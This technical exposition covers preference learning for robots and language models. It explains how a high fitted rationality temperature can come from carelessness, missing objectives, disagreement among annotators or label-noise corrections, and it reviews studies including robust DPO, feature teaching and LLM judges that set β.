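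In their simulations, people demonstrated paths through four grid worlds and always picked the best path they had considered. The researchers varied which paths those were and which paths the robot assumed. The table shows the average regret over 24 cases of each kind, relative to a robot that knew the person's real options:

| Did the person consider the best option? | The robot's assumed options | Typical effect on the robot's confidence | Average regret |
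|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | Too confident | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | Too confident | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | Not confident enough | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | Unclear | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad paths and picked the one that crossed slightly less lava. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred longer paths and more lava.

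Freedman and colleagues kept β fixed, so they did not measure how a fitted temperature would change. It should rise whenever the robot's list contains better options that the person never considered. Suppose someone demonstrates a route worth 2 points, the best they could think of, and the robot assumes they rejected a route worth 3. If those are the only two options on its list, the best-fitting β is zero, even though the person made no mistake.

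Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst case less likely. But following this advice will give a designer who watches the temperature more false alarms. The best check is to show people the options they supposedly rejected and ask again. Someone who switches had probably overlooked the better option, while someone who keeps their choice has a reason that the robot's model doesn't include. If a person does something that isn't on the robot's list of options, the list is wrong, whatever the temperature.

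### People who want different things

Pooling choices from several people can produce a high temperature even if all of them are careful and the model has every feature they care about. Suppose everyone judges routes only by distance to the table, with a β of 3, but some want the cup nearer and others want it farther away:

| Share who want it nearer | How often the group picks the nearer route | Fitted β | Same person agrees with themselves | Two random people agree |
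|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 3.00 | 91% | 91% |
| 90% | 86% | 1.83 | 91% | 76% |
| 80% | 77% | 1.22 | 91% | 65% |
| 60% | 59% | 0.37 | 91% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 91% | 50% |

In an evenly divided group, the fitted temperature is infinite, although each person would repeat 91% of their answers. When each person is fitted separately, ten choices per person are enough to tell almost everyone's direction, and each person's temperature returns to about a third. Separate fits also distinguish a divided group from an objective that is missing for everyone, because if every member were like the woman in the running example, each fit would still give a β of 0.45.

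The designer needs more than one answer from each person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly split between strong, opposed preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how common each type of preference is. A second answer helps because indifferent people would repeat themselves 50% of the time instead of 91%, as the last row of the table shows. The review also mentions two other sources of information: asking people to pick the best of three answers and recording how long they take to decide.

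Pooled choices can also favor the answer that people value less on average. If 70% of people prefer answer A by 1 point and the other 30% prefer B by 3, then at β = 1 the group picks A 53% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores A slightly higher, and its fitted temperature is about 10 if the difference between the answers is set to one point. Yet people value B more by 0.2 points on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that aggregate choice frequencies can't reliably reveal the average reward unless choice probabilities increase linearly with reward differences, which they don't in the Bradley-Terry model.

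Many companies reduce several votes on each pair to a majority label before training, which hides the disagreement. In the group where 80% want the cup nearer, the majority of a large panel would almost always choose the nearer route, and the fitted temperature would fall almost to zero. A designer using the temperature as a diagnostic should fit it to the individual votes.

To detect hidden context, *Distributional Preference Learning* has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range could come from a feature missing for every annotator or from a difference between annotators, so the designer still needs to know who gave each label.

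### A separate β or rating scale for each annotator

Giving each annotator in a mixed group their own β can make disagreement look like carelessness. In the group where 80% want the cup nearer the table, a model with one shared reward and non-negative coefficients gives the majority a β of 3 and everyone else a β of 0, so the minority's choices have no influence on the reward. If the group is split evenly, the model can fit either half's preference and treat the other half's choices as random.

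Allowing negative coefficients fixes this example, because the minority then gets a coefficient of −3. It doesn't help when people disagree about which features matter, since someone who cares mostly about a feature with little weight in the shared reward still looks careless. Asking people the same questions more than once can distinguish such a person from someone who really is careless.

Differences in how people use a rating scale can also look like noise. *PEBS* corrects for how far each person stretches the scale (the slope) and where they start on it (the offset). For 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, this reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, or by 8.6%. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%, and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%.

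An offset cancels when one person compares two answers, so most of this improvement doesn't affect the temperature of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to within-person comparisons. Offsets would matter if a developer built pairs from different people's ratings, because a strict rater's favourite answer could then lose to one that a lenient rater disliked. The correction also left accuracy on preference pairs at 68.3%, because a straight line with a positive slope can't change the order of two answers. Rating scales therefore don't explain the pairs the model gets wrong.

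Only one of the 1,394 people had a negative slope, which suggests that few of them wanted the opposite of what the reward model had learned. However, the method pulls uncertain slopes towards the average, so it may have estimated some other negative slopes as positive. A low positive slope is ambiguous in the same way as a low β, because the rater may avoid the ends of the scale or may care about something that the reward model doesn't capture.

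### Noisier people or different tastes

Economists have argued for years about how to separate differences in noise from differences in taste. They call a difference "scale heterogeneity" if it multiplies all of a person's coefficients by the same factor, as a change in β does, and "taste heterogeneity" if it changes their relative weights. Hess illustrates the distinction with travellers who trade time against money. If a higher income halves only a traveller's sensitivity to cost, they will pay twice as much to save a minute, but if it halves every coefficient, they will pay the same as before and choose less consistently.

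Hess uses this example to show that models written in terms of willingness to pay can represent groups with different price sensitivities, as long as income multiplies the cost term and not the whole utility. Some researchers had claimed that these models couldn't do this because they have only one scale parameter.

The data may not be able to identify a personal noise level when people also differ in their tastes. The generalised multinomial logit model of Fiebig and colleagues gives each person a scale factor in addition to individual tastes. Critics, including Hess and John Rose, argue that this model's better fit doesn't show that people differ in noise, because only the product of the scale factor and the tastes affects choices. A model without a scale factor can produce the same products by letting the coefficients rise and fall together across people, so the generalised model may only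 fit better because its distribution of coefficients is more flexible.

A robot can use the ratio between coefficients from this debate. Suppose the robot also measures how level the cup stays, and one person's fitted weights are 1 for the table and 0.5 for keeping the cup level. A second person with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has different tastes, while a third with weights of 0.5 and 0.25 has the same relative tastes as the first but may be noisier or care less about the whole task. But an independent missing feature also shrinks all the coefficients by roughly the same factor, so the third person could equally well be careful and have a strong preference about something the robot doesn't measure. With only one feature, as in the running example, the robot has no ratio to compare, so every difference between people looks like a difference in scale.

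## What to do when the temperature is high

When the fitted temperature is 2.2 where 1 would be normal, the right change for the designer to make depends on the cause. To narrow down the cause, the designer can check how often the person gives the same answer twice, whether the model's errors cluster in some groups of choices, and whether the same β still fits in a new task or scene.

### Combining the evidence

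| Fitted temperature | Same answer twice | Errors by group | New task or scene | Favoured cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As often as the model predicts | No pattern | Stays high | Carelessness | Strong |
| High, and higher on easy choices | As often as predicted | No pattern | Varies with the share of easy choices | Label flips | Moderate |
| High | More often than predicted | Large in some groups | Changes | Missing objective or consistent habit | Strong for one of the two, none for which |
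| High | More often than predicted | No pattern | Changes | Missing objective or habit unrelated to anything on record | Moderate |
| High for the group, normal for each person | More often than predicted | Differ by person | Varies with who answers | People who want different things | Strong with many choices per person, weak with a few |
| Normal or low | Slightly more often than predicted | Large where two features conflict | Rises sharply | Missing objective correlated with a known feature | Moderate |
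| Normal | As often as predicted | No pattern | Stays normal | Nothing missing in these tasks | Weak for other tasks |

Repeating more questions gives the designer much stronger evidence. The woman is about 120,000 times more likely to give the same answer twice on 76 of 100 pairs if the robot lacks the body feature than if she is careless with a β of 0.45. For 15 of 20 pairs, the same result is only about 8 times more likely. To tell a missing feature from a habit, the designer still needs an assigned task or a conversation.

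A few labels from different people can't replace repeated labels from the same person. In the *HateXplain* dataset, three annotators judge whether each post is hateful or offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that three labels per post can't distinguish a real difference in standards from noise, since one annotator may have misread the post. If the designer finds real disagreement, they can fit several reward functions and estimate how common each one is. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping every annotator's labels separate, which makes such mixture models possible.

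### Discounting, obeying and learning

If the evidence favours a missing objective, the robot can respond in several ways. In the running example we can compare them by the average reward the woman gets, above what she would get if the robot picked a route at random:

| What the robot does | How often it takes the route she picks | Average reward above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores her choices and picks at random | 50% | 0 |
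| Learns from them with only the table feature | 61% | 0.50 |
| Takes whichever route she picks | 100% | 0.79 |
| Learns both features | 84% | 1.00 |

Discounting her choices works worst here, because they would have taught the robot something true about the table. When the woman pushes the arm away from her body, discounting protects the robot from learning something false about the table. A low β does not distinguish these cases. Discounting also leaves the person's actual concern unmet, as in Bobu and colleagues' experiment, so she has to push the arm away again on the next task. Underestimating β is usually safer than overestimating it, but a robot that keeps discounting someone who is right will never do what she wants.

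Obeying her works better, but she has to choose every route herself, which takes her attention. The robot also repeats her mistakes, which a robot with both features could avoid.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. At each step, a simulated person ordered one of ten actions, whose reward depended on ten features. The maximum-likelihood robot estimated the feature weights from all the orders so far and took the action that scored best under them, even if the person had ordered a different one. With the right features, the robot gradually learned to disobey mistaken orders and earned more than a robot that always obeyed. When it lacked some of the features, it disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot.

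Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it would have been with only the right features, but it still earned more than a robot that always obeyed. With enough orders, it could learn to give the extra features no weight, so it eventually earned as much as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

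### Checking the first orders

Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect missing features. During a trial period of ten orders, it obeys every order and calculates, for each one, which action it would have taken if that order had been its only evidence. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts to act on its own estimates. If the share is low, it keeps obeying.

The check relies on a theorem about maximum likelihood. After a single order, the robot can choose any weights that make the ordered action look good, so it refuses only if no weights make that action the best one. For example, suppose three routes pass 10, 20 and 30 centimetres above the table, and the woman picks the middle one because it is farthest from her body. A robot that considers only height above the table could explain a choice of the lowest or the highest route, but no weight on height makes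 the middle one best.

This check does not depend on temperature, because a maximum-likelihood robot picks the same action whatever temperature it assumes. In the simulations, a robot with the check earned more reward than one without it when features were missing, and the same amount when none were.

The check depends heavily on the number of options. In the running example, the woman chooses between two routes, and either choice is best under some weight on the table. The robot would follow every first order and find nothing wrong. The same happens with ten actions and nine features if the features vary independently, because every action is then best under some weights, so a robot that lacks one of the ten features would pass. With many options and only a few features, a careless person will sometimes pick an action that isn't best under any weights, and the check will raise a false alarm.

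### Teaching the robot a new feature

To do as well as the last row of the table above, the robot needs the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues let the person teach it with "feature traces". To teach distance from her body, the woman moves the arm from right beside her to a position where she no longer minds it. She only has to make sure the feature gets steadily weaker along the way. She doesn't have to put a number on any position, which people find hard.

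A neural network then learns a feature value φ for every position s, using the Bradley-Terry formula on pairs of positions from the same trace:

$$P(s \text{ has more of the feature than } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

A trace with 21 positions contains 210 such pairs, so ten traces give 2,100. Another term in the loss encourages all the traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low value.

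In an online study with a simulated arm, non-experts taught the robot useful features this way. The results were less clear when novices had to teach it every feature from scratch. The method assumes that the person knows what was missing, which is reasonable when they have just corrected the robot. It also assumes that the robot's raw data contain the relevant information. For example, the robot can't learn how far away the woman is, however many traces it gets, if its data don't record where she is sitting.

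The designer can also drop the feature list and learn a flexible reward directly. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compares such a method with feature teaching on a real robot arm, using a simulated person. When one or more features were missing, the flexible method did better, even though feature teaching received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. But a flexible reward can fit almost any behaviour in a single scene, so the designer can no longer use the temperature as a warning that something else is missing.

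### Asking targeted questions

Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but the person never taught that feature properly. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances. Merker and colleagues, who give each feature its own β, point out that the robot can't tell from her demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it, because the demonstrations depend only on the product of the feature's β and its weight. More demonstrations of the same kind won't resolve this, so the robot names the feature and asks her to demonstrate what to do about it.

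In the user study, the gain from naming the feature was only 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experimenters had told every participant all four goals beforehand.

Giving another demonstration is tiring, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replace it with choices between two paths. The robot first sorts its features into three groups and adjusts its beliefs about the weights accordingly:

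- It keeps what it has learned about features that the person demonstrated well.
- It discards what it has learned about features that she neglected.
- It assumes a weight near zero for features that a language model considers irrelevant to the task.

It then picks the pair of paths for which it expects the person's answer to be most informative. Because it is uncertain mainly about the neglected features, the two paths usually differ in those features. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

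In simulation, the adjusted beliefs gave 13% more reward than standard question selection after five questions, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 31%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more. People found the questions easier with an explanation, though they didn't rank the versions with explanations significantly higher. They rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for people who had given demonstrations in the earlier study. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

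When the robot asks someone to think only about the laptop, it gets no information about how to trade off the laptop against the table. In simulations with one neglected feature, reward peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much priority the named feature should have over the rest.

Like the earlier method, this one works only for features already on the robot's list, and its user study also gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The language model adds another risk because it may class an unusual concern of the woman's as irrelevant. The robot then starts with a weight near zero for that concern and, when it explains its questions, assumes the concern has no influence on her answers, so her answers can't correct the mistake. An open question, such as why she chose the route farther from the table, could reveal a concern that isn't on any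 list.

### What a flip correction does to a minority concern

Developers of language models often assume that unexplained labels are mistakes and change the training loss to correct for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume random label flips at a rate ε. Let L(A ≻ B) be the ordinary loss for a label that prefers A to B. Their corrected loss is

$$\hat L_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected} \succ \text{chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

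Random flips with probability ε multiply the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε, and dividing by this factor restores it. If the assumption holds, the corrected loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean ones. The correction requires roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. The corrected loss works for DPO and for separate reward models.

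The correction works well when the flips really are random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the preference labels at random. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On HH-RLHF, with ε set to 0.1, the corrected loss improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

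To see what the loss does to a real concern, suppose a share q of the labels on some kind of pair goes to the less popular answer. Averaging the corrected loss over these labels and minimising it gives a fitted probability for that answer of

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

| Labels for the less popular answer | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
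| 20% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0% | no minimum |

Suppose one rater in ten always prefers the medical answer that warns about a drug interaction, while the others prefer the shorter answer without the warning. With an assumed flip rate of ε = 0.1, the fitted model predicts that nobody wants the warning. With ε = 0.2, widening the score gap between the answers always lowers the loss, so the gap grows until training stops or a penalty limits it. If every rater preferred the shorter answer and 10% of the labels were flipped at random, the counts would be the same and the ε = 0.1 correction would be right. Only rater identities or repeated questions could distinguish random flips from a real minority preference.

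An older "conservative" loss adds the reversed term instead of subtracting it and has no denominator. It moves the fitted probability towards 50%, so with ε = 0.1 a minority share of 10% becomes 18%. This underestimates how strongly people prefer the popular answer, but it doesn't remove the minority share.

In the running example, the flip correction removes the warning along with the supposed noise. With the table as the only feature, the fitted β rises from 0.45 to 0.57 at ε = 0.1 and to 0.77 at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.26 it reaches 1, so the temperature looks normal. If a designer set ε to 0.39, the share of HH-RLHF labels that Pan and colleagues report as possible noise, β would grow without limit.

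Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, but held-out choices can't distinguish β = 0.45 with no flips from β = 1 with 26% flips here, because both make the same predictions.

### Noise estimates for individual labels

Newer methods estimate a separate flip probability for every comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) justifies this by attributing noise mostly to outside causes, such as distraction or malicious changes to the labels. If the noise comes from a missing objective, the extra flexibility can do more damage than a constant ε. Suppose a flip model's inputs include how close each route comes to the woman, while the reward model's inputs cover only the table and its β is fixed at 1. In pairs where the route nearer the table also brings the cup closer to her, the reward model predicts that she will pick that route 73% of the time, but she picks it 27%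 of the time. The flip model can fit her choices exactly by assigning these pairs a flip probability of 100%, which reverses her preference.

Some methods deliberately correct minority preferences. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on training image generators, treats mistaken labels as one kind of minority preference and favours the label that better matches the general public's view. That may suit a product for the general public, but it discards the pattern a designer needs to find a missing objective.

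*PLC-DPO* (2026) includes checks against a model confirming its own errors. In a test with 20% of the labels reversed at random, the method gave the reversed labels an average flip probability of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the rest. It also applies only 1.9% of its total correction in the first fifth of training. On unaltered data, its flip estimates tended to be high where a separate reward model disagreed with the label. This is weaker evidence, because two reward models may disagree with a label for the same bad reason.

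### Letting a language model set β

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues use a language model to decide which preferences to trust. They are concerned with errors such as the conjunction fallacy. After reading a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. For each comparison, a judge model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects such a bias, and the coefficient becomes

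$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, the values for their larger dataset, a choice with D = 0.3 gets β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets β = 0.05. The judge can therefore strongly affect the reward model. If three labels with D = 0.5 favour one answer and a single label with D = 0.3 favours the other, the reward model scores the answer with one label about 2.6 points higher.

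Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions that tempt people into known biases. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. Every question came with one unbiased and one biased answer, and the researchers simulated the human labels, usually with three biased labels for each unbiased one. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used reinforcement learning to train a language model with it. On CogBias, the language model picked the unbiased answer this often:

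| Biased labels per unbiased label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model picked it 42.4% of the time. On BRU, with three biased labels for every unbiased one, the method reached 49%, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. The test set had only 21 questions, though. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, since they mostly rescale the scores.

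The method depends on the judge's accuracy. On the 21 types of bias in CogBias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. On the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, it improved by at most 1 point. For some types, the judge's scores were the reverse of what they should have been, and the researchers corrected them using 20 examples per type with known answers. A developer without such examples couldn't make this correction.

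### When the judge has the same blind spot

Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores. Even when the noise reduced the judge's accuracy from 83% to 57%, the changes to β did more good than harm on average. But if the judge and the reward model are missing the same objective, the judge's errors are all in the same direction.

Suppose a judge in the running example also considers only the table. The judge suspects a bias and gives D = 0.5 whenever the woman picks the route farther from the table, and gives D = 0.3 otherwise. After refitting with the resulting values of β, the robot's weight on the table rises from 0.45 to 4.2. The robot then expects her to pick the nearer route 99% of the time, but she picks it 61% of the time. Discounting her choices of the farther route, most of which were right by her own reward, removed a warning sign and made the robot nearly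 certain.

The experiments don't test this case, because every question had a known correct answer and a known bias. For CogBias, the judge and the reward model both came from the Mistral 7B family, so they may well share some weaknesses. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they want risks being paternalistic, and they limit the method to errors that psychologists have long studied.

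Using several judges helps only to a limited extent because their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. At that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide less than five would. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that mixing model families doesn't make the errors independent when all the judges get the same prompt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model grading another model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

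Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared errors. They can reveal a missing objective only if some of them involve it, so a developer should include some choices that the judge would discount, and ask the same people about them again. The woman would repeat 69% of her discounted choices, whereas a careless person with β = 0.45 would repeat 39%. Someone who falls for the Linda problem may also repeat their answer, but will often change it once they see why it can't be right. The woman has no reason to change her choice when the judge points out that the other route was closer to the table.
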